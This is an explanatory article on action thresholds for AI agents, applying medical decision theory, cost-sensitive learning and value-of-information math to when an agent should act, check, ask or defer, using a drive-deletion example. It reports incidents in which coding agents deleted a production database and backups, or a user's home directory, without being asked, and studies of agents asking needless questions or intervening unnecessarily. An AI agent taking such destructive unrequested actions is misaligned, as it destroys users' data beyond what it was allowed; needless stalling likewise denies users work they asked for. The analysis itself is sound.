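# Action thresholds for AI agents: when to act, find out more, or defer to a person

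## The choice an uncertain agent faces

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or changing settings on a company's servers. Often it cannot be sure that an action is right. An action threshold is the probability of being right above which acting is better than leaving things alone. The idea is part of decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Doctors have developed it furthest, for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. An agent deciding whether to delete a file that somebody may still need faces much the same choice.

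An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. According to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic gives the example of a travel expense claim. Claude transcribes the receipts, categorises them and submits them through the employer's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap or which other rules may apply. Nobody scripted a response in advance, so the model has to decide what to do next.

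### Four options at every step

The agent now has four options. It can act, here by resubmitting the charge in an altered form. It can leave things as they are. It can gather information first, by finding the expense policy or asking the traveller a question. Or it can defer, which means handing the decision to a person. Asking and deferring are easy to confuse because both interrupt somebody. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents estimate and use their own uncertainty, distinguishes them by whether the agent keeps the decision, as it does when it asks for clarification. The survey also lists re-planning as a possible response, but re-planning only replaces one step with another, and the agent has the same four options for the new step.

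An agent chooses between acting and asking even when nobody notices the choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that an agent which calls a tool or commits a change has chosen not to ask for guidance. Of these choices, only the pauses can be counted. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had stopped in a sample of half a million completed turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague request and in 11% to get approval before acting. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions.

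No option is best in general. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) ranks agents' responses to uncertainty by sophistication, with abstaining lowest, probing the source of the confusion next, and asking well-chosen questions highest. That may be a fair ranking of abilities, but it is a poor guide to what an agent should do, since one that can ask an excellent question may still do better to continue the task. Anthropic observes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

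Statisticians and doctors studied this choice decades before AI agents existed. Lin and colleagues trace the information-gathering side to Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments and Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. In 1970 Chow gave a rule for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories: withhold the answer when the best guess is too improbable. The worse it is to withhold an answer, the less probable a guess can be and still be given. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without further tests, and in between the doctor tests and decides based on the result. In "learning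 to defer", a line of computer science research from 2018 onwards, a program hands a case to a human expert when its expected loss exceeds the expert's, counting the expert's own mistakes and the burden of asking. Lin and colleagues found almost no work on uncertainty in language-model agents from before 2024. *Value of Information* (2026) now applies Howard's idea to the question of when an agent should speak to its user.

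### The drive that looks abandoned

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's cloud account, the rented computers and storage on which the company runs its software. It finds a storage drive that looks abandoned. Deleting the drive gains 10 if it is abandoned and loses 190 if somebody still uses it. Leaving it alone counts as 0. The agent can check the access log, which shows when anyone last used the drive, for a loss of 0.5. It can also interrupt the owner, either to ask for a fact or to hand over the decision, for a loss of 2 in both cases.

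| Option | Drive is abandoned | Drive is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | +10 | −190 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Check the access log first | −0.5, plus the result of the choice that follows | −0.5, plus the result of the choice that follows |
| Ask the owner | −2, plus the result of the choice that follows | −2, plus the result of the choice that follows |

The units are arbitrary. If each is worth ten dollars, deletion would either save the company $100 in storage fees or lose it $1,900 worth of work, and the owner's time is worth $20. The benefit of acting, B, is 10 and the harm, H, is 190, both measured relative to leaving the drive alone.

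Probability here means a degree of belief. An agent that puts the probability of abandonment at 92% is as sure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 92 of the 100 balls are red. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and the payoffs in the table are utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability, and decision theory recommends the option whose expected utility is highest. For deletion at 92%:

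0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 190 = 9.2 − 15.2 = −6

Leaving the drive alone is worth 0, so it is better than deleting it, even though the drive is very probably abandoned. If the probability that it is abandoned is 98%, the same calculation gives 9.8 − 3.8 = 6, and deleting it is better. The value of checking the log or asking the owner cannot be calculated from the table in this way, because it depends on what the agent would do with each possible answer.

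The numbers are invented, but agents have deleted live data in much the same way. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. In a statement printed by Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it had deleted the storage volume to fix a credentials mismatch, and that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. It could have chosen any of the other three options. It could have found out more by reading Railway's documentation or checking whether the volume was shared between environments, such as the live system and a test copy. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* lists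 both among the checks the agent said it had skipped. It could also have asked Crane or left the mismatch alone. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covers a similar mistake, in which the agent took a developer's home directory for a temporary backup.

### One confidence level for every step

A single confidence threshold for every action, such as "act above 90%", ignores the payoffs, so it can be too lax for one action and too strict for another. At 92% confidence, an agent following this rule deletes the drive and loses 6 on average. Suppose the agent can instead label the drive "possibly unused". A correct label saves somebody a little time later and gains 1, while a wrong one takes a moment to remove and loses 1. At 80% confidence the label is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, but the rule prevents the agent from attaching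 it. Raising the threshold to 99% would prevent the bad deletion, but it would also block the deletion at 98%, which is worth 6, and nearly all the useful labels.

Some systems nonetheless use a single cutoff. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each step, and the system computes an uncertainty score for the proposal, for example from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output. If the score is below a selected cutoff, the agent takes the step; otherwise a larger model, rather than a person, takes over. A single cutoff may do little harm where all mistakes in a task are about equally serious. It is less suitable for an agent that both adds labels and makes deletions in a cloud account, where a wrong deletion can do more harm than a wrong label. *Value of Information* criticizes confidence cutoffs on related grounds, arguing that the value of asking the user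 a question depends on how much the answer would improve the final action, which in turn depends on the stakes.

Most agent actions are more like the label than the deletion. Of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' traffic, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made this classification, and some of the actions may have been simulated. If the figure is right, the sample still contains about 8,000 irreversible actions, which a cutoff tuned to the typical action would not be designed for.

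Stakes can also change while the agent's evidence stays the same. At the time of the PocketOS incident, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once and nobody could undo it. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since recovered the data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can reverse it. Deleting the wrong volume on Railway now does much less harm, provided somebody notices within two days. An agent can therefore reasonably delete a volume with much less confidence that it is the right one than it needed before.

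### A wrong probability or a wrong threshold

An agent can delete a drive it should have left alone because its probability is wrong or because its threshold is wrong. Suppose 92% of the drives that look like this one are abandoned. An agent that puts the probability at 99% calculates that deletion is worth 9.9 − 1.9 = 8, and it would be right to delete if 99% were correct. Another agent correctly puts the probability at 92% but deletes anyway because it treats anything over 90% as good enough. Either way the company loses 6 per drive on average. Better evidence or a correction to its estimates would help the first agent but not the second, which needs to take account of the costs.

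The same faults can make an agent too cautious. If 99% of such drives are abandoned, an agent that puts the probability at 92% will leave them alone and forgo a gain of 8 each time. An agent that estimates the probability correctly but requires 99.9% before acting will do the same.

Biased probabilities and a wrong threshold can lead to the same behavior. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in an agent's probabilities has the same effect as moving its threshold by that amount in the opposite direction. An agent that has the right threshold but overrates every step by five points behaves exactly like an accurate agent whose threshold is five points too low. You therefore can't tell from a record of what an agent did which fault it has. The PocketOS agent's explanation, "I guessed instead of verifying", is only weak evidence that it acted on a low probability, and so had the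 wrong threshold, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to Crane's question.

To separate the two faults, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict decisions people had made, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic. Each model then chose between going ahead with its prediction and escalating, the researchers' term for deferring. In one condition, they also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. Because they had supplied the probability, they could measure the model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it switched from mostly deferring to mostly going ahead. They then withheld the figure and used how often the model deferred to infer the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy.

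The implicit thresholds ran from 53% to over 100%. (A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model deferred more often than not however accurate it was.) The self-estimates ran from 76% to 97%, against average accuracies of 75% to 80%, and did little to predict the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, but was still among the models most inclined to defer. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy in most conditions, yet its threshold was barely above 50%. The analysis relies heavily on the assumption that a model treats its own unstated estimate just as it treats a figure in the prompt. If it does not, some of what the method counts as overconfidence may be an effect of the threshold instead. Newer models have also overtaken all eight, so the particular scores matter less than the finding that a model's self-estimate and its threshold can vary independently.

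An accurate probability helps an agent only if it affects what the agent does. Lin and colleagues describe a robot benchmark in which agents showed a "yes-man" pattern, proceeding despite uncertainty about what they were seeing and about the physical situation. They note that bad probabilities aren't necessarily the cause, because a model can produce a usable signal of uncertainty that the part of the system selecting actions doesn't use.

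Other agents hold back when they have no reason to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of requests from the same source for *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. One request in each pair called for intervention, meaning a clarifying question or a change to the user's constraints, and the other did not. Models could recognise the requests that called for intervention, but they also intervened where a single action was acceptable on every admissible reading of the user's preferences. An agent in that position does not need to find out what the user prefers, even though it may be quite unsure.

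## The probability at which acting beats waiting

The action threshold for deleting the drive must lie between 92%, where deletion loses 6 on average, and 98%, where it gains 6. Pauker and Kassirer published a formula for such thresholds in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test. In the 1975 version, a doctor with no further tests to order must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease.

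### Four outcomes and one threshold

Two options and two possible conditions of the patient make four outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, label their utilities U1 to U4:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

If p is the probability of disease, the expected utilities are:

Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

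Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × (U1 − U3) − (1 − p) × (U4 − U2). Here U1 − U3 is the benefit B, which treatment gains for a patient who has the disease. U4 − U2 is the harm H, which treatment does to a patient who doesn't have it. Treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

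Medical papers usually print the right-hand side as 1 / (1 + B/H), which is the same number.

For the drive, "treat" means delete and "disease" means abandoned. With B at 10 and H at 190, the threshold is 190/200, or 95%. At that probability, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 9.5. If leaving an abandoned drive alone also did some damage, say by exposing old customer data, B would be larger and the threshold lower.

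The rule is often easier to use with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Acting is better when the odds exceed H/B, which is 19 to 1 for the drive. Acting is better at a probability of 98%, which is odds of 49 to 1, but not at 92%, which is 11.5 to 1.

| Harm relative to benefit (H/B) | Action threshold | Highest acceptable chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
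| 1/19 | 5% | 95% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The percentages at the top of the table are close together, which can make a large change look small. If the harm of deleting a live drive doubles to 380, the threshold rises only from 95% to 97.4%, but the acceptable chance of error falls by almost half, from 5% to 2.6%.

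### Unequal costs

Acting whenever success is more likely than not is the right rule only when B and H are equal. If the cloud provider holds deletions for two days, as Railway now does, the harm from a wrong deletion might be 10 in staff time instead of 190 in lost work, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Now suppose a password may have leaked, and disabling it gains 190 if it has and loses 10 if it hasn't. The threshold is 10/200, or 5%, so if the chance of a leak is above that, the agent should disable the password even though it is very probably safe.

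Medicine has examples of both low and high thresholds. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012) puts the benefit of blood thinners for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at between 3.5 and 60.8 times the harm from bleeding, which gives a threshold between 1.6% and 22.2%. The paper's other example is a stem cell transplant for acute leukaemia. Compared with the alternatives, a transplant raises the share of patients alive and free of leukaemia after four years by 12 percentage points, but raises deaths from the treatment by 16 points. With a benefit (B) of 12 and a harm (H) of 16, the threshold is 57%.

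B and H are differences between outcomes, so the formula still holds when a correct action involves some loss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, H is 5 − 0 = 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

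### The same rule in machine learning

Computer scientists arrived at the same threshold from a different problem. A classifier that maximises accuracy implicitly uses a cutoff of 50%, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the cutoff that minimises expected cost from a table of costs for each combination of prediction and truth. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) writes this cutoff as FP / (FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false alarm and FN the cost of a miss, each measured relative to the right answer. For an agent, a false alarm is a wrong action and a miss is a forgone benefit, so FP is H and FN is B.

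In Elkan's example of a credit card company, the threshold depends on the size of the purchase. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance to the customer. On a $100 purchase, refusing rather than approving therefore gains $120 if the purchase is fraudulent and loses $22 if it isn't, so the company should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds 22/142, or about 15%. On a $1,000 purchase, the threshold is 40/1,060, or about 4%. The threshold also varies for an agent that deletes drives of different sizes, because the storage fee and the amount of work at risk differ from drive to drive.

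Elkan also shows that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the best decision unchanged. But all payoffs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that a widely used set of German loan data breaks this rule. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. The error does not change the threshold, because it adds the same amount to both entries for good customers, but it makes the bank's total costs wrong.

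A similar mistake with the drive would change the decision. Deleting an abandoned drive saves 10 in wasted fees, but someone might count that 10 twice, once as a gain from deleting the drive and once as a loss from leaving it alone. B would then be 20 and the threshold would fall to 190/210, or 90.5%, so the agent would delete at 92%.

### Two states and known costs

The formula is simple because it relies on many assumptions. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) lists the assumptions of the 1975 model, including that the patient either has one particular illness or does not, that an effective treatment exists, and that the benefit and the harm are both finite.

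Real situations seldom have only two states. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, list the restriction to two states as a limitation of their threshold model. A drive that isn't abandoned might hold live data or an old copy that somebody could restore in a few minutes. Expected utility can handle any number of states, but a single threshold works only if H is an average over all the ways of being wrong. Suppose half the drives in use hold live data, worth 370, and half hold copies, worth 10. The average is 190 and the threshold is 95%. If the agent then learns that this drive holds no live data, H falls to 10 and the threshold to 50%, although none of the payoffs has changed. An agent that applies a fixed 95% threshold to every drive will miss this change.

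The harms that go into the formula can also be hard to estimate. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), Jacobs, Keter and colleagues asked groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, to list the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act when needed. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share given to needless action is H / (H + B), which is the threshold. In their final weighing, four groups put the threshold for treating drug-resistant tuberculosis at 50% to 53%. But for switching an HIV patient to second-line drugs, one group arrived at 24% and another at 42%.

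Even a formally calculated threshold depends on which consequences are counted. In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculated when hospital patients should get drugs to prevent blood clots. When only health counted, patients benefited from the drugs once their risk of a clot reached 0.3%. When the drugs also had to cost less than $100,000 for each year of healthy life they added, the threshold rose to 1.0%. That change would cut the share of eligible patients from 75% to 7% of 41,036.

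The usual reply is that a decision maker doesn't need exact values for the harms. Gouvernet and colleagues point to sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain numbers to see whether the decision changes. If the harm of deleting a live drive could be anything from 90 to 390, the threshold lies between 90% and 97.5%. An agent that is 98% sure should delete the drive wherever the harm falls in that range, and one that is 80% sure should not. At 92%, the decision depends on whether the harm is below 115, so a better estimate of the harm would be useful. Sensitivity analysis works for the drive because the range of thresholds is narrow compared with the range of probabilities the agent might have. In the clot example, most patients fall within the range of thresholds, 0.3% to 1.0%, so what happens to them depends on which estimate of the harms is used.

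### Counting a risk twice

The formula also requires p and the utilities to be independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues show what can go wrong when they aren't, using a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in patients with a previous clot. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of the patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The researchers set the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8% and treated a bleed as being as bad as a clot.

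If a doctor takes "disease" to mean a new clot, and also measures the benefit of treatment by the new clots it prevents, the threshold for the probability of disease is 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%. Nobody's risk of another clot is likely to be that high, so almost nobody would get the drug. This calculation counts the risk of a new clot twice, as the probability of disease and as part of the benefit. The paper instead treats the disease, here the tendency to form clots, as certain and calculates a threshold for the risk of a new clot. That threshold is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%, and the average placebo patient's risk, 7.1%, is above it.

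The two figures are related, since 5.9% is 83% of 7.1%. Treatment is also right by the 83% figure if a doctor compares that figure with the probability that the patient has the tendency, which is taken as 100% after a first clot. The mistake is to compare the 83% with the probability of another clot.

An agent can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose that 8% of drives like this one are in use, and that deleting a drive in use causes an outage half of the time, with a loss of 380, and otherwise does no damage. The average harm from deleting a drive in use is 190, as before. If the agent takes "wrong" to mean "causes an outage", it puts the probability of being wrong at 4%. If it still uses 190 as the harm, it counts the chance of no damage twice, because the 190 already includes it. The agent then calculates that deletion is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 190 = 2, when deletion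 loses 6 on average.

The remedy removes the double counting, but the threshold still depends on how much each outcome matters to the person concerned. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%.

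### When the right action fails

A treatment can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. Health economists call this therapeutic risk, as distinct from the diagnostic risk that the patient never had the disease. The PocketOS agent took both risks, since deleting the volume might not have fixed the credentials mismatch even if the volume had been disposable.

If the diagnosis is correct, suppose the action works with probability s and otherwise does no good or harm. The average benefit then falls to s × B, and the threshold rises to H / (H + s × B). For example, if deleting an abandoned drive stops the charges only 80% of the time because backups are sometimes still billed, the threshold rises from 95% to 190/198, or 96%. The effect is larger when the threshold is low. If disabling a leaked password keeps an intruder out only half the time, the threshold almost doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. If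 failed attempts do enough damage to cancel the average benefit, acting isn't justified at any probability.

The existing theory covers all of this if B is the average benefit of acting on a correct diagnosis, including cases where the action fails. The benefit in the pulmonary embolism figures is already an average of this kind, because it is the reduction in deaths among treated patients, some of whom still die. The economists Felder and Mayrhofer argued for including the effect of treatment in the probability of disease instead of the utilities, to better describe what doctors do. Djulbegovic and colleagues replied that both methods give identical results under expected utility. The results differ only under theories that account for regret.

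### Expected utility or regret

In these theories, regret is the difference in utility between what a person chose and what, in hindsight, they should have chosen. Failing to treat a sick patient brings a regret of B, and treating a healthy one brings a regret of H. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, recommend the option with the lowest expected regret. If the patient is sick with probability p, the expected regret is (1 − p) × H for treating and p × B for not treating. These are equal when p = H / (H + B), which is the same formula as before.

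Tsalatsanis and colleagues get the numbers by asking the doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, the regret of failing to give a necessary treatment and the regret of giving an unnecessary one. A doctor who answers 60 for the first and 30 for the second has a threshold of 30/90, or 33%, regardless of the benefits and harms measured in trials.

Regret moves the threshold away from H / (H + B) if large regrets count disproportionately more than small ones. In Fujii and Osaki's model, a person also gets satisfaction from having chosen better than the alternative, and a number k sets how much regret and satisfaction count. They use a cubic function, so doubling a difference in utility multiplies the regret or satisfaction by eight. This replaces B with B + 2kB³ and H with H + 2kH³ in the formula, which increases the larger of the two by a greater proportion. In their example, a patient with a cough may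 have pneumonia, and treatment has a benefit of 0.45 and a harm of 0.2. The threshold is 31% without regret and 20% when k is 3. A patient who puts the probability of pneumonia at 25% stays at home in the first case and sees a doctor in the second.

Fujii and Osaki assume that the benefit is at least as large as the harm. For the drive, the benefit is much smaller than the harm, and the same algebra raises the threshold. It goes from 95% to 98.8% when the payoffs are scaled down to 0.04 and 0.76 to fit their model and k is again 3. An agent that is 98% sure would then leave the drive alone and give up an average gain of 6.

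Whether regret should raise the threshold depends on whose regret it is. If a wrong deletion would distress the owner, that distress is a real consequence and should be counted in H like any other. If nobody would be distressed, the higher threshold only costs the company money. A more basic objection to expected utility, noted by Gouvernet and colleagues, is that it requires people to be able to rank every possible outcome, which is hard when the outcomes are matters of life and health. They also observe that people accept the method more readily for decisions about populations than for decisions about individuals. That favours using it for an agent that makes thousands of similar choices for a company, because the company gets the average result.

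### What physicians do

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested the model against doctors' decisions, using an online survey of 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians. Each participant read six short cases, three about pulmonary embolism and three about acute leukaemia, and decided whether to treat. The researchers varied the ratio of benefit to harm within each set. They held the probability of embolism at 50% throughout, and in the first case of each set they told participants the probability above which expected utility favours treatment.

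| Case | Would treat the embolism | Would treat the leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Harm low relative to benefit | 41 of 41 | 36 of 41 |
| Base case | 40 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| Harm high relative to benefit | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |

The participants responded to harm in the direction that the formula predicts, but they withheld treatment more often than it predicts. Expected utility favoured treatment in all six cases, yet the participants withheld it in 78 of 246 decisions, 58 of them in the two cases with high harm.

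The researchers compared these decisions with three thresholds for each participant. Expected utility matched 68% of the decisions. A threshold based on the participant's own regret ratings matched 76%. A "dual-process" threshold, which mixes calculation with intuition, matched 85%. The odds of a match with the dual-process threshold were 2.61 times those for expected utility and 1.75 times those for regret. (The paper prints these two ratios the wrong way round, as their confidence intervals show.)

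The better fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The regret and dual-process thresholds are based on each participant's own ratings, so they include more information for matching individual decisions than the expected-utility threshold, which is the same for everyone. The sample was also small, with 41 participants, only 16 of whom had ever treated acute leukaemia. Each participant gave one yes or no per case, so the study can't show at what probability any of them would have switched.

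The dual-process model can reproduce experts' treatment threshold without explaining it, because the weight it gives intuition is finely adjustable. Most experts recommend blood thinners only when the probability of embolism exceeds 95%, far above the calculated range of 1.6% to 22.2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012) suggest that a doctor whose last patient bled badly may feel that the harm outweighs the benefit. If intuition has a weight of 0.77 out of 1, the model gives a threshold of 96.6%, but at 0.78 the threshold exceeds 100% and the doctor never treats.

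Some thresholds are stable. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians began treating flu at a probability of about 63% before they saw the result of a home test and 59% after it. Others depend heavily on how researchers measure them. The students in the study by Jacobs and colleagues put the threshold for treating drug-resistant tuberculosis at about 50% when they weighed the harms, but their decisions on written cases implied a threshold of 36%. The gap was much wider among the 214 hospital doctors surveyed by Mittman and colleagues. Asked what risk of a clot they considered high, the median doctor answered 5%. In practice, doctors who used a risk calculator prescribed preventive drugs half the time at a risk of 0.55%. Those who did not use it prescribed them to 76% of patients, which implies a threshold of about 0.3%. The survey also measured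 the same threshold with a differently framed question, and the doctors' answers to the two questions had almost no correlation.

Anybody who wants to give an agent a human threshold therefore has to choose between the threshold people state and the one their decisions imply, which differ about tenfold for clot prevention. An agent trained to imitate decisions would copy the effects of habit and of the last bad outcome as well as any expertise. In the 2014 cases with high harm, it would learn to withhold treatment most of the time, even though treatment was the better choice given how bad people said each outcome would be. The physicians may have had good reasons, such as harms that the case descriptions left out, but their decisions alone don't reveal them. It is safer to ask people how bad each outcome would be and calculate the threshold from their answers. Those answers will also vary,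 as they did among Jacobs's students. But the owner of the drive can see a figure of 190 for lost work and say it is wrong, whereas a threshold inferred from past decisions provides no such figure to correct.

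## When finding out more is worth its cost

An agent that is 98% sure the drive is abandoned gains 6 on average by deleting it, but it gains more if it reads the access log first. The agent should check the log and follow the result only if its probability that the drive is abandoned lies between a lower and an upper testing threshold. Pauker and Kassirer derived these two thresholds for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, and called them the "testing" and "test-treatment" thresholds. As *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* puts it, having a test available splits the decision threshold in two.

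### The two testing thresholds

A test's reliability depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it detects, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of other cases it wrongly flags as true. Suppose the log check flags 95% of abandoned drives as abandoned, but also 2% of drives in use. It might miss an abandoned drive because a backup program still reads it every night, and it might wrongly flag a drive in use because somebody opens it only once a year for an audit.

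If the agent deletes the drive only when the log reports "abandoned", it gains 10 when the drive is abandoned and the log shows it. It loses 190 when the drive is in use and the log reports otherwise. It also pays 0.5 for the check in every case. With p as the probability that the drive is abandoned, the average result is:

p × 0.95 × 10 − (1 − p) × 0.02 × 190 − 0.5 = 13.3p − 4.3

| Probability that the drive is abandoned | Leave it alone | Delete it now | Check the log and follow it |
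|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −150 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 0 | −90 | 2.35 |
| 92% | 0 | −6 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 98% | 0 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

At the lower testing threshold, checking is worth the same as leaving the drive alone, so 13.3p − 4.3 = 0 and p = 4.3/13.3, or 0.32. At the upper one, checking is worth the same as deleting the drive now, which is worth 200p − 190. Setting the two equal gives p = 185.7/186.7, or 0.995. For any test with sensitivity Se, false-positive rate FPR and cost T, the formulas are:

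Lower testing threshold = (FPR × H + T) / (FPR × H + Se × B)

Upper testing threshold = ((1 − FPR) × H − T) / ((1 − FPR) × H + (1 − Se) × B)

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gets the same formulas by comparing the expected costs of the three strategies instead of their expected gains.

Checking the log therefore beats both immediate choices when the probability that a drive is abandoned is between 32% and 99.5%, which extends well above the action threshold of 95%. At 98%, deleting without checking loses an average of 3.8 per drive because some drives turn out to be in use. The check removes nearly all of that loss, but the agent loses 0.5 by checking and about another 0.5 because the log wrongly reports some abandoned drives as in use. An agent that stops looking for evidence once the probability passes 95% forgoes an average of 2.7 per drive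 at 98%.

Odds make the size of the range easier to understand. A report of "abandoned" is 47.5 times as common for abandoned drives as for live ones (0.95/0.02), so it multiplies the odds that the drive is abandoned by 47.5, the result's likelihood ratio. A report of "in use" has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.98, so it divides those odds by about 20. If the agent starts out 98% sure that the drive is abandoned, a report of "in use" lowers the probability to 71%, and the agent should then leave the drive alone.

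The agent needs odds of at least 19 to 1 that the drive is abandoned before deleting it. A report of "abandoned" multiplies the odds by 47.5, so it can justify deletion only if the odds are already at least 19/47.5, or 0.4, which is a probability of 29%. A report of "in use" can prevent deletion only if the odds are below about 372 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. If the check were free, it would be worth running between these two probabilities, but its cost of 0.5 narrows the range to between 32% and 99.5%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the thresholds for tuberculosis tests in this way, by weighting the treatment threshold with the two likelihood ratios.

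The range also depends on the stakes. The European Society of Cardiology's 2013 guidelines on stable coronary artery disease recommended no testing when the probability of disease was below 15% or above 85%. The society reasoned that non-invasive tests were wrong about 15% of the time, so outside this range a doctor would make fewer mistakes without them. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025), Böttcher and Felder point out that this ignores the cost of testing and treats an unnecessary treatment as being as bad as a missed one. With the payoffs for the drive, a free test of the same accuracy is useful between 77% and 99.1%. At 50%, where the cardiologists would test, a positive result would raise the probability only to 85%, and the agent would still leave the drive alone.

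### What information is worth

The value of information is the average result of deciding after learning something, minus the average result of the best decision available now. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), measured it as an increase in expected utility. Howard measured it as a buying price, the most a decision maker should pay for the information.

For the drive, the two measures give the same number, because the payoffs are already in units of utility and the cost of the check is subtracted from them. The measures can differ when the decision maker dislikes risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example with two departments of one company. One department can do nothing or take an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The other can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance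 of losing $2,000. Either could learn the outcome of its gamble in advance. Over a range of moderate risk aversion, the information about the even gamble is worth more in expected utility, but the information about the favourable gamble has the higher buying price. If a company's agents work on separate problems but compete for the same investigation budget, the company should therefore have them report buying prices.

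University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an engineering course, defines perfect information as the forecast of an expert who is always correct, a clairvoyant. At a probability of 95%, an agent that knew the truth would delete the drive 95% of the time, gaining 10, and otherwise leave it alone, for an average gain of 9.5. Without the information, both options are worth 0, so perfect information is worth 9.5. The log check is imperfect information, and at 95% it is worth 8.8 before subtracting its cost.

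At 99.9%, perfect information is worth only 0.19. Deleting the drive now is worth 9.8, and knowing the truth would only prevent a loss of 190 in one case out of a thousand. The check costs 0.5, so it is not worth making, however accurate it is. Real checks are never perfect, but the value of perfect information is still useful because an agent can calculate it from p, B and H alone, and can reject any check that costs more without knowing how accurate the check is.

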